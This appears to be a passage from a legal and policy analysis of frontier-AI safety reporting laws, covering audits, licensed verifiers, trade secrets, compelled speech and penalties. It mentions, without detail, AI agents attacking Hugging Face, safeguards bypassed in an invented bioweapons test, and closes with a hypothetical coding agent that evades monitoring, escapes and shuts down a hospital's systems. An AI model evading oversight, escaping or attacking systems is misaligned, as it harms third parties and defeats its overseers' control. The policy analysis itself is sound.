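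In September 2026, a separate group of senators was negotiating an AI bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was in talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on their draft. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

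None of the four proposals has become law. In August, the FRONTIER Act's supporters were pressing for a committee vote in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Senate talks had also stalled by the end of that month, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

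### Outside audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois chose an audit that checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework could still pass every year. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the same kind of audit for large developers. Under the bill, the auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records and describe any material departures from the framework.

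The FRONTIER Act would add a second check for very large developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on the response. The verifier would also have seven days to report that new information had overturned an earlier favourable finding, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would require verification for fewer companies than the June draft, which covered all large developers.

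Verifiers would consider safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This standard is open to dispute because no one can reliably estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to a biological attack. A verifier who chose a low estimate could approve almost any useful product.

Verifiers would also depend on fees from the few companies they judge. To address this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, yearly reviews of the market by Congress's audit office, and the threat of losing the licence if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But it shields verifiers from most lawsuits. Someone injured by a model could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil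 cases. The main check on verifiers would therefore be the risk of losing their licence, which depends on oversight by the office that grants it.

Advocacy groups want the checks to be compulsory and government to set the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". A compliance audit alone would not satisfy them, because the auditor measures the company against a framework the company wrote itself.

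### Can a small office use what it receives?

One objection to all these designs is that the government lacks the staff to interpret the reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the June draft puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, about 220 times CAISI's current appropriation and 33 times the proposed budget.

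The objection is weaker than these figures suggest for the reports that state laws now require. If five companies each send a summary every quarter, an office receives 20 a year, and one competent analyst could read them all. Checking them is much harder, because officials would need the test records, access to the model, computing power and people who can test it to find out whether a summary understates a danger. More money would not solve this in California, because its office has no right to the records. The objection is strongest where officials can demand a great deal, as in the EU, or would hold the models themselves, as under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

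Trahan's office says private verifiers would help because they could adopt new methods faster than a federal regulator. It also argues that sharing reports and enforcement with state attorneys general would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Both measures would bring in more people to examine the companies, but federal officials would still have to decide whether a verifier's methods were adequate, when to withdraw its licence and whether a 72-hour warning justified shutting down a model.

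The FRONTIER Act authorises no appropriation for the Under Secretary to do this, and the fees it would collect from large developers may cover only the cost of registration. A separate Obernolte bill would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, and the House Science Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act would send the reports to the Under Secretary's new office and gives CAISI no part in reading them. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department combined CAISI with that office, the government's experienced testers could work in a different office from the one that holds the companies' confidential reports.

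## Secrecy, trade secrets and constitutional limits on compelled reports

A full safety report can contain instructions for causing harm. In the invented biological-weapons case, the transcripts of the January test would include 38 pieces of dangerous advice and the prompts that got past the safeguards. Other parts may describe how the company monitors its models, which would help someone trying to steal the weights, or the methods testers used to draw out the model's full ability, which a competitor could copy.

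A prompt that defeats a safeguard becomes harmless once the developer fixes the safeguard, but a protocol for making a pathogen stays dangerous. The score alone, 38 out of 50, would help almost no attacker. Disclosing it would embarrass the company, but that alone does not make it a trade secret. Oregon's definition of a trade secret, which appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), requires that the information give its user a chance of a business advantage over competitors who lack it. A company might still argue that competitors could learn from a bad score which training methods to avoid.

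### How the state laws keep reports secret

California and New York let developers redact the documents they publish, and exempt the documents developers send to the state from public-records laws. No official has to approve the redactions first. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so the attorney general may be able to obtain it later.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' whistleblower reports and internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, according to the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries. The office may have to omit most details from its yearly anonymised report on incidents, because there are so few large frontier developers that readers might guess which one had an incident.

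SB 53 expressly lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, but it has no matching provision for internal-use summaries. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, lets the state's AI office pass on both incident reports and internal-use summaries, and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. The bill exempts internal-use summaries made under section 1421 from the public-records law, but the duty to send them is in section 1422, which looks like a drafting error. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the bill also requires the AI office to let developers submit the summaries confidentially.

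Neither statute has an exception that lets officials release a confidential report when the public needs to know what is in it. Oregon has such an exception in its drug-price law, which requires manufacturers to explain large price increases to a state agency. The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports. The total had passed 10,500 by December 2023, according to the industry's figures in the Ninth Circuit opinion, and the agency had never published any of the claimed information. The claims may have been valid, but Oregon's experience shows that officials may leave a public-interest exception unused. Oregon's lawyer said it was possible that the industry's lawsuit had influenced the agency.

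### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts use three main tests for laws that compel disclosure, including strict scrutiny and intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

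The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted government interests other than preventing deception.

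In a release summary, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement fits *Zauderer* well because it is a plain fact about a product on the market. A developer's conclusion that its model is unlikely to help with a biological attack fits less well because it is a judgement that experts may dispute.

#### Reports to an agency

California has argued that the First Amendment does not apply to confidential reports to the state. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, rejected this argument in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). The law in that case required online businesses to report whether their services might harm children. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions on a controversial subject and, in effect, act as censors for the state.

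The court reached a similar result that year in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had required large social media companies to tell the state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories of content. The court again applied strict scrutiny, because choosing those definitions meant taking a position on disputed political questions.

In the Oregon case, the judges looked more closely at whether a report to an agency differs from a public statement. Judge Lucy Koh's majority opinion favoured Oregon's view that it often does, and that strict scrutiny should apply only when a company must express a political or ideological message. Koh pointed out that two other appeals courts had upheld ordinary reporting duties on this reasoning, one covering large cash payments and the other investment managers' holdings. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1988 that a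 state could collect financial forms from professional fundraisers and publish them itself, even though it could not make the fundraisers recite the figures to donors.

But the Ninth Circuit did not make this view a rule. PhRMA, the drug industry's association, wanted courts to presume that strict scrutiny applies to every compelled report unless it counts as commercial speech. The majority found that the drug-price reports were commercial speech and survived intermediate scrutiny, so Oregon would win under either approach.

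The choice between the two approaches could matter a great deal for AI. The drug reports counted as commercial speech because they described products on sale and helped buyers negotiate. An internal-use summary may describe a model that the company never sells, and no customer reads it. If courts presumed strict scrutiny, that confidential summary might face a stricter test than the public one, even though it burdens the company less.

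A state could answer that an internal-use summary contains no compelled opinion. SB 53 requires a company to summarise assessments it has already made, so the company reports what it concluded instead of forming a view at the state's request. The majority in the Oregon case reasoned similarly about price increases, holding that a manufacturer needs no opinion to report "as a matter of historical fact" which factors it considered. Judge Carlos Bea disagreed. He accepted that Oregon could demand prices and revenues but thought the demand for reasons compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. By his reasoning, a duty to report test scores would be easier to defend than a duty to report the company's judgement of what they mean.

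Oregon also told the court that it would accept a list as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". A light reporting duty is easier to defend in court, but officials would learn very little from an AI safety report that short.

Even under strict scrutiny, California could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and that a confidential report to one office is a narrow way to pursue it. A company might reply that the report does not prevent anything, because the office cannot demand the underlying tests or block a model. Oregon faced a similar objection, that it had no evidence its reports would lower drug prices. The majority answered that the law was meant to reduce the gap in knowledge between buyers and sellers, and that the reports plainly did so. But the judges applied intermediate scrutiny, and a court applying strict scrutiny could demand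 stronger proof.

The subject of the report matters too. A duty to assess weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control asks about physical and financial harm. If a legislature added political bias or misinformation to the list, the duty would look much more like the one in *X Corp.*

#### xAI's challenge

The first major case for AI companies concerns training data. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data since January 2026. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment and is a taking of the company's trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest on its face but argues that the case is worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

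In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law during xAI's lawsuit. The judge treated the required summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI came closest to winning on this First Amendment claim. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

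xAI appealed. Its main argument, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises it, is that California had defended the law only by pointing to consumer curiosity, which even the lower court agreed was not enough. California replied that transparency for the public is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against the government, supported transparency in its brief. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that such laws can break this monopoly on information. The appeals court heard xAI's request on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days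 later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A ruling for xAI on the ground that consumer curiosity does not justify compelled disclosure would do little damage to confidential safety reports, because consumers don't read them and California requires them for public safety. A broader ruling on when strict scrutiny applies could threaten them.

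The Supreme Court may settle that question first, because PhRMA has asked it to review the Oregon decision. PhRMA (2026) argues in its petition that the lower court should have applied strict scrutiny. In its reply brief, PhRMA (2026) adds that profit margins, research costs and explanations of pricing decisions describe neither the drug nor the terms of a sale. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026), as the case is now called, lists a brief from the AI company xAI. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

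### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret can be property, and publication can destroy its value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered health and safety data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency. The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

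- Before October 1972 the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and could not claim a taking.
- From then until September 1978 the law did guarantee it for trade secrets, and the government would owe compensation if it broke that promise.
- After September 1978 companies knew that the agency could use and disclose much of the data. By submitting data anyway, they accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell their products.

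California's and New York's internal-use summaries resemble the data from the middle period. Both states promise confidentiality, so if either later published a summary containing a real trade secret, the developer would have a strong claim to compensation. A legislature that wants to be able to publish reports should therefore say so before it receives them, because changing the terms is much safer for later reports than for those it already holds. The usual remedy for a taking is compensation, so a takings claim would not normally stop publication if the state were willing to pay.

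In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the full First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England, blocked the disclosure provisions of a Massachusetts law even though companies had advance notice of them. The law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts offered the companies nothing in return except permission to keep selling a lawful product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court likewise treated the ordinary sale of produce as a right, unlike the sale of dangerous pesticides. It is an open question whether selling a frontier model is more like selling produce or selling pesticides. The states' own findings about catastrophic risk support the comparison with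 pesticides, but the states do not require a licence to sell a model.

The Ninth Circuit gave trade secrets less protection than the First Circuit did. It applied a flexible test that weighs the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action, according to FindLaw. The court rejected PhRMA's argument that every publication under Oregon's public-interest exception would be a taking, but a manufacturer could still sue over the publication of a particular secret. PhRMA objects that the judges treated companies in a highly regulated industry as having no right to expect secrecy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). This argument is stronger for frontier developers than for drug companies, because governments began regulating developers only recently.

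A company also has to show that it has a secret. The judge in xAI's case accepted that datasets and details about them could be trade secrets, but found the complaint too "generalized, abstract" (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). A developer objecting to a safety report would have to identify the method or result it wanted to protect, perhaps in a sealed filing.

None of these cases suggests that sending a confidential report to an agency is itself a taking, since the secret keeps its value as long as the agency doesn't disclose it. The practical worry is that more people will know the secret. The trade group NetChoice said the outside audits and data sharing proposed in the Great American AI Act could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

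### Demands for business records

Companies can also object under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), favours the government. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later required them to report on their compliance. The Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information. The Court added that even "official curiosity" could justify a demand, because agencies may check that companies are obeying the law.

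An internal-use summary should pass easily, because the legislature authorised the demand and the summary concerns a defined set of risks that the law addresses. A company also cannot refuse because the summary might incriminate it, since corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

Broader demands carry more constitutional risk. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly records on all their hosts, without suspicion of any particular host. An AI law that required logs of all customer conversations would raise a similar problem, but logs of a developer's own tests contain little that is private to anyone else. The Supreme Court has also held that a business must usually be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before the government punishes it for refusing. The state AI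 laws largely meet this requirement for missing reports, because the attorney general must win in court before a company pays the penalty.

### Federal public-records law

The state exemptions do not bind federal agencies. Anyone can ask CAISI for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. For decades, most courts treated information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

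The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

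Under this rule, an unpublished biological-weapons score would probably qualify even if publishing it would hurt only the company's reputation. Scores the company has put in a system card would not qualify. Results that CAISI's own staff produced would not qualify either, because the agency did not obtain them from anyone, but it could still withhold parts that revealed the company's secrets. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm to a protected interest before they withhold a record, and judges disagree about whether this brings competitive harm back into the test. Congress could avoid the dispute by exempting AI safety reports by name.

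### What an outsider can find out

The rules that protect secrets also hide breaches from outsiders. To show that a company broke its duty to send an internal-use summary, an outsider would need to know that the company made an assessment and then sent no summary or a false one, all of which is confidential. A company may also lawfully send no summary for a quarter if it made no assessment, because it has nothing to summarise.

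A lawsuit would not easily fill the gap. In federal court, a plaintiff usually has to allege facts that make a breach plausible before demanding the company's documents. A judge can let the lawyers read those documents under a secrecy order, but only if the case gets that far. xAI weakened its claims by describing its own datasets too generally. An outsider suing over a secret report would have to make general allegations, because the company and the state hold all the details.

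Public release summaries are easier to check because anyone can see when one is missing, and researchers can test the model and compare their results with the developer's account. They can't test a model that only the company's staff can use. Outsiders are therefore least likely to find a breach involving these internal models, for which the state relies most on confidential reports.

#### A register of filings

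A state could narrow this gap by publishing a register of who filed and when, without the reports' contents. The New York State Senate's bill already requires the AI office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Those statements identify a company and its owners, so the list does not show whether the company later sent its safety summaries. In California, someone could ask the Office of Emergency Services for its log of filings. The exemption covers the reports and does not mention a log, but the office might refuse for another reason.

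Readers could use a register to spot a missing summary only if it listed two details that California's law does not require anyone to publish. One is the due date, because a developer may choose its own reasonable schedule. The other is a statement from the developer, for any quarter without an assessment, that none took place. Without that statement, readers could not tell a lawful gap from a breach.

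Such a register would cost little and raise few constitutional problems. A filing date is rarely a trade secret, and the state would be publishing its own record. Incident reports need more care, because attackers would know where to look if an entry showed that a company had just reported an incident. The state could delay publishing those entries.

A company that sent two empty pages every quarter would still have a perfect record on the register. Officials could list the risks each summary covers. This would show whether a company had mentioned loss of control, but not whether it had covered the subject honestly.

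#### Ways to check the contents

A company could also publish a cryptographic hash of each summary when filing it. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different code. If the company added some random text to the summary before calculating the hash, nobody could work out the contents from the code. A court that later obtained the summary could use the hash to confirm that the company had not rewritten it, but not that it was accurate.

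A state could let outsiders examine each summary by publishing it after, say, three years, with dangerous details removed. By then researchers might know enough about the model to recognise a false claim, although the time limit for suing might have run out. Under *Monsanto*, the state would be much safer from a takings claim if it announced this rule in advance and applied it only to later reports.

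A neutral reader could compare a summary with the assessment while both are still secret. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could do this if their work covers the summaries. A public statement of whether the two matched would give outsiders evidence without revealing the contents. Until then, the company's employees are best placed to notice a false summary. California also keeps employees' reports to the state out of public records, so an outsider will usually learn of a false summary only if an employee tells someone besides the government.

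## What counts as a violation and how public authorities enforce the duty

An attorney general can get past much of this secrecy with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The proof the office then needs depends on how the company broke the law. SB 53's penalty clause (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) applies to a company that fails to publish or send a "compliant document", makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. New York's clause is nearly identical. In practice there are five breaches: no report, a late report, an incomplete report, a false report, and a truthful report showing that the company broke its own framework.

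Both clauses penalise only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but one that hid an incident would owe no penalty under either clause.

### What the attorney general must prove

In a case over a missing report, the attorney general must show that the company was a large frontier developer, that something triggered the duty, and that the company did not report. This is easy when a company releases a model without a public report. If the missing report is an internal-use summary, the attorney general may first have to find an assessment in the company's files, because the company owed no summary if it had done no assessment. The penalty clauses don't require proof that the company meant to withhold the report, so an honest oversight is still a violation.

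The clauses do not explicitly cover late reports, but for incidents this hardly matters, because they penalise a failure to report "as required" by the section that sets the deadline. The dispute would be about when the reporting period began. New York's 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident occurred or, as in the FRONTIER Act, from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. New York's statute does not specify which date applies if the two differ, but an engineer's message on Monday about an escaped model and an injured person could probably start the 72 hours, even if managers reached their conclusion on Friday.

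In California, a company can change the schedule for its internal-use summaries by telling the state in writing. The New York State Senate's text requires the state's AI office to agree to any change, so a court would have a definite date to enforce.

Proving that a report is incomplete is easy when the law lists what it must contain. A New York incident report, for example, must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. A thin summary of test results is harder to challenge, because the laws do not define "summary". The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that two sentences about a 50-task test do not summarise it. The safety framework is easier to judge, because it must describe ten topics "in detail".

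For a false report, the attorney general must prove that a statement about catastrophic risk, or about how the company manages it, was false or misleading in a way that mattered. The ban on such statements covers confidential summaries as well as published documents. The good-faith exception applies only if the company was both honest and reasonable.

In the invented biological-weapons case, the March version of the model gave usable help with four tasks out of 50. Suppose the company reports that it helped with none. If a hidden fault in the scoring software caused the error, and staff had made sensible checks, the exception should protect the company. The exception should not apply if the person who wrote the report worked from memory and never looked at the results, because the statement was honest but careless. It also would not apply if that person knew about the four tasks. The statutes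 don't specify who must prove good faith, though courts usually put that burden on the party relying on an exception. According to the California Assembly analysis, the legislature added the exception late in drafting, in the same amendments that cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A complete and accurate report can also show that the company violated the law. Suppose the company had released the January version, which gave usable help with 38 tasks, and published that score, although its framework barred release above 20. The release would violate the law even though the report complied with it, and the good-faith exception would not apply because it covers only statements.

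*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces the approach of letting companies write their own rules to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. This approach works only if the rules contain definite commitments. A company that promised to "take appropriate measures" above 20 could release the January version and argue that it had done so.

The first public dispute of this kind came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied the accusation. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that government should set the standards, partly because companies have allegedly reinterpreted their own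 safety requirements.

A company can also change its framework, and New York gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. If a company released a model on the first of the month and published a weaker framework on the twentieth, the attorney general would need internal records to show which version applied at release. In Illinois this cannot happen until 2028, when the framework duty begins, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

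### Who can sue, and for how much

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue over these breaches, and the court sets the penalty. California's and New York's laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation but do not define severity.

| Regime | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Maximum for one quarterly summary missing for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
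| New York and Illinois | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offender, in each state |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Federal and state attorneys general | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | $90 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No quarterly summary due |

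The state figures assume that a court would count one missing summary as one violation, no matter how long it stayed missing. This reading is more likely because the state laws do not make each day a separate violation.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $185 million a day. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of this revenue, and the $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes. The federal draft's $90 million equals about 12 hours.

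If a company of this size skipped four summaries in a row and every court imposed the maximum penalty, it would owe $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois. The $24 million total is just over three hours of the company's revenue.

Once a company has missed a deadline in California, further delay does not raise the maximum penalty, so the penalty gives it little reason to file at all. Under the federal draft, the maximum would rise by $1 million for each day of delay. New York already uses a daily penalty for a less important document. After a hearing, and without going to court, its AI office can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day the developer lacks a current ownership statement.

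The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal draft may nevertheless be more lenient than the state laws, because those laws do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day and a company could commit several violations in one day. That could be true if a company missed a summary, lied about a test and broke its framework on the same day. But for a single missing summary, the draft's maximum penalty would exceed California's on the second day and New York's maximum for repeat offenders on the fourth.

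The European Commission can impose far larger fines. Under the AI Act, it can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, including refusing a request for documents or giving incomplete or misleading answers. It gained this power in August 2026 and is the only authority that enforces these rules. At the rate of its third quarter, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion, so a 3 percent fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

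A signatory that misses a deadline in the EU's voluntary code of practice has not necessarily broken the AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that even the Commission's guidelines only give its interpretation of the law. To fine a company for a late Model Report, the Commission would have to show that the delay breached the Act itself.

### Expected penalties and what they leave out

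A simple way to judge a penalty is to multiply it by the chance that the company has to pay:

**Expected penalty = chance of detection × fine**

If the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $100,000. A company that cares only about money will comply if this exceeds what it would gain by breaking the law.

For a routine summary, $100,000 may be enough. The Commerce Department's much broader survey might have taken 330 hours a year, which would cost $66,000 at $200 an hour. A few short summaries should cost less.

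A $1 million fine would not deter a company from hiding a bad result if an honest report would force it to delay a release at a cost of $50 million, even if detection were certain. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $500 million, which only the EU's maximum fine could reach.

A lie is harder to detect than a missing report and may benefit the company more, yet the state laws set the same maximum penalty for both.

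The formula overstates the threat in one respect, because after a violation is detected the attorney general must still decide to sue, obtain the evidence and win, and the court may choose a small penalty. Subpoenas do not always produce the evidence quickly. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state served one on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 while investigating an attack on Hugging Face by the company's experimental AI agents. The state later alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

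The formula also leaves out court orders. A judge can order a company to file a report and impose further penalties if it disobeys, so the company cannot pay the fine and still not report. The federal draft would expressly let attorneys general seek such orders. The California and New York penalty clauses provide only for monetary penalties, so either state would have to rely on another law to get an order. New York's statute preserves existing remedies, and the state's attorney general has a general power to seek orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

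The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, not on SB 53 (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake.

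Damage to a company's reputation can hurt it more than the fine. Customers, investors and other governments learn from a lawsuit that a developer may have concealed a danger, and the developer may have to hand over documents that lead to further claims. But a secret breach does no damage to a company's reputation until someone reveals it, so bad publicity makes being caught worse without making it more likely.

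### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against developers even without a federal reporting statute, under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the investigation began that summer.

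The FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make executives testify.

These demands require a company to disclose much more than a quarterly summary does, but the FTC can't punish a company for failing to file that summary with California. It would have to show that the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, for example by publishing a system card that described safeguards the model did not have. It does not need to prove intent to deceive. But a first offence under this general power usually leads to an order to stop, with civil penalties only if the company later disobeys.

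The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a U.S. House bill, would give the FTC a reporting duty to enforce. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in March 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor. The FTC would have a year to write rules requiring companies to publish some information about their models and submit other information to the agency. The rules would have to cover models' performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including how they handle questions about biological weapons and cybersecurity. A company's private red-team test might not count as such a benchmark, so the FTC would have to decide whether to require those results under the bill's broader reference to testing.

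The bill would treat a breach of these rules like a breach of the FTC's existing rules on unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC could seek civil penalties for a first offence if the company knew or should have known that the rule prohibited its conduct. The maximum was about $53,000 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A report 90 days late could cost a company about $4.8 million, which is more than the penalty in any of the three states but about 5% of the penalty in the Great American AI Act draft. At least 14 days before taking action, the FTC would have to tell the company that the law covers it. Small or new businesses would have three months without penalties.

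Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a similar plan in September. Their bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the four senators compared system cards to nutrition labels.

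The comparison fits a system card better than an internal-use summary, because the people endangered by internal use may not be customers. H.R. 8094 would avoid part of this problem by making a breach of its rules an offence in itself, so the FTC would not have to show that a missing report misled a buyer. But its duties apply to companies that provide access to a model or services from it, so a developer that kept its only model in-house might not have to report.

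The FTC would also decide which companies to pursue. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's task force on AI, as Curi notes, so the official in charge of enforcement also helps run the administration's AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the consequences of breaking safety rules "cannot be subject to political whims". A per-day fine or a clearer definition of a breach would not solve that problem, because a public official would still have to choose to bring the case.

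## Private lawsuits that a statute would authorise

A legislature could let private people sue over a missing report when the attorney general does not. American statutes offer three models. In a damages claim, an injured person sues for her own losses. In a citizen suit, a member of the public asks for an order to comply and for penalties that go to the government. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of any money recovered.

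| Design | Likely plaintiff | What the plaintiff must prove about an unfiled report | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages claim | Someone the model harmed | It was due, the company did not send it, and this caused the harm | The plaintiff |
| Citizen suit | An advocacy group or affected resident | It was due and the company did not send it | The treasury |
| Qui tam suit | An employee with inside evidence | It was due, the company did not send it and, in most versions, knew that it should | The treasury, less the plaintiff's share |

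### A damages claim

Suppose a company assesses a coding agent it uses internally, finds that the agent may evade monitoring, and never sends California the internal-use summary. Two months later the agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers. If SB 53 allowed damages claims, the hospital could probably prove the reporting violation once it obtained the company's files, and it could certainly prove its losses.

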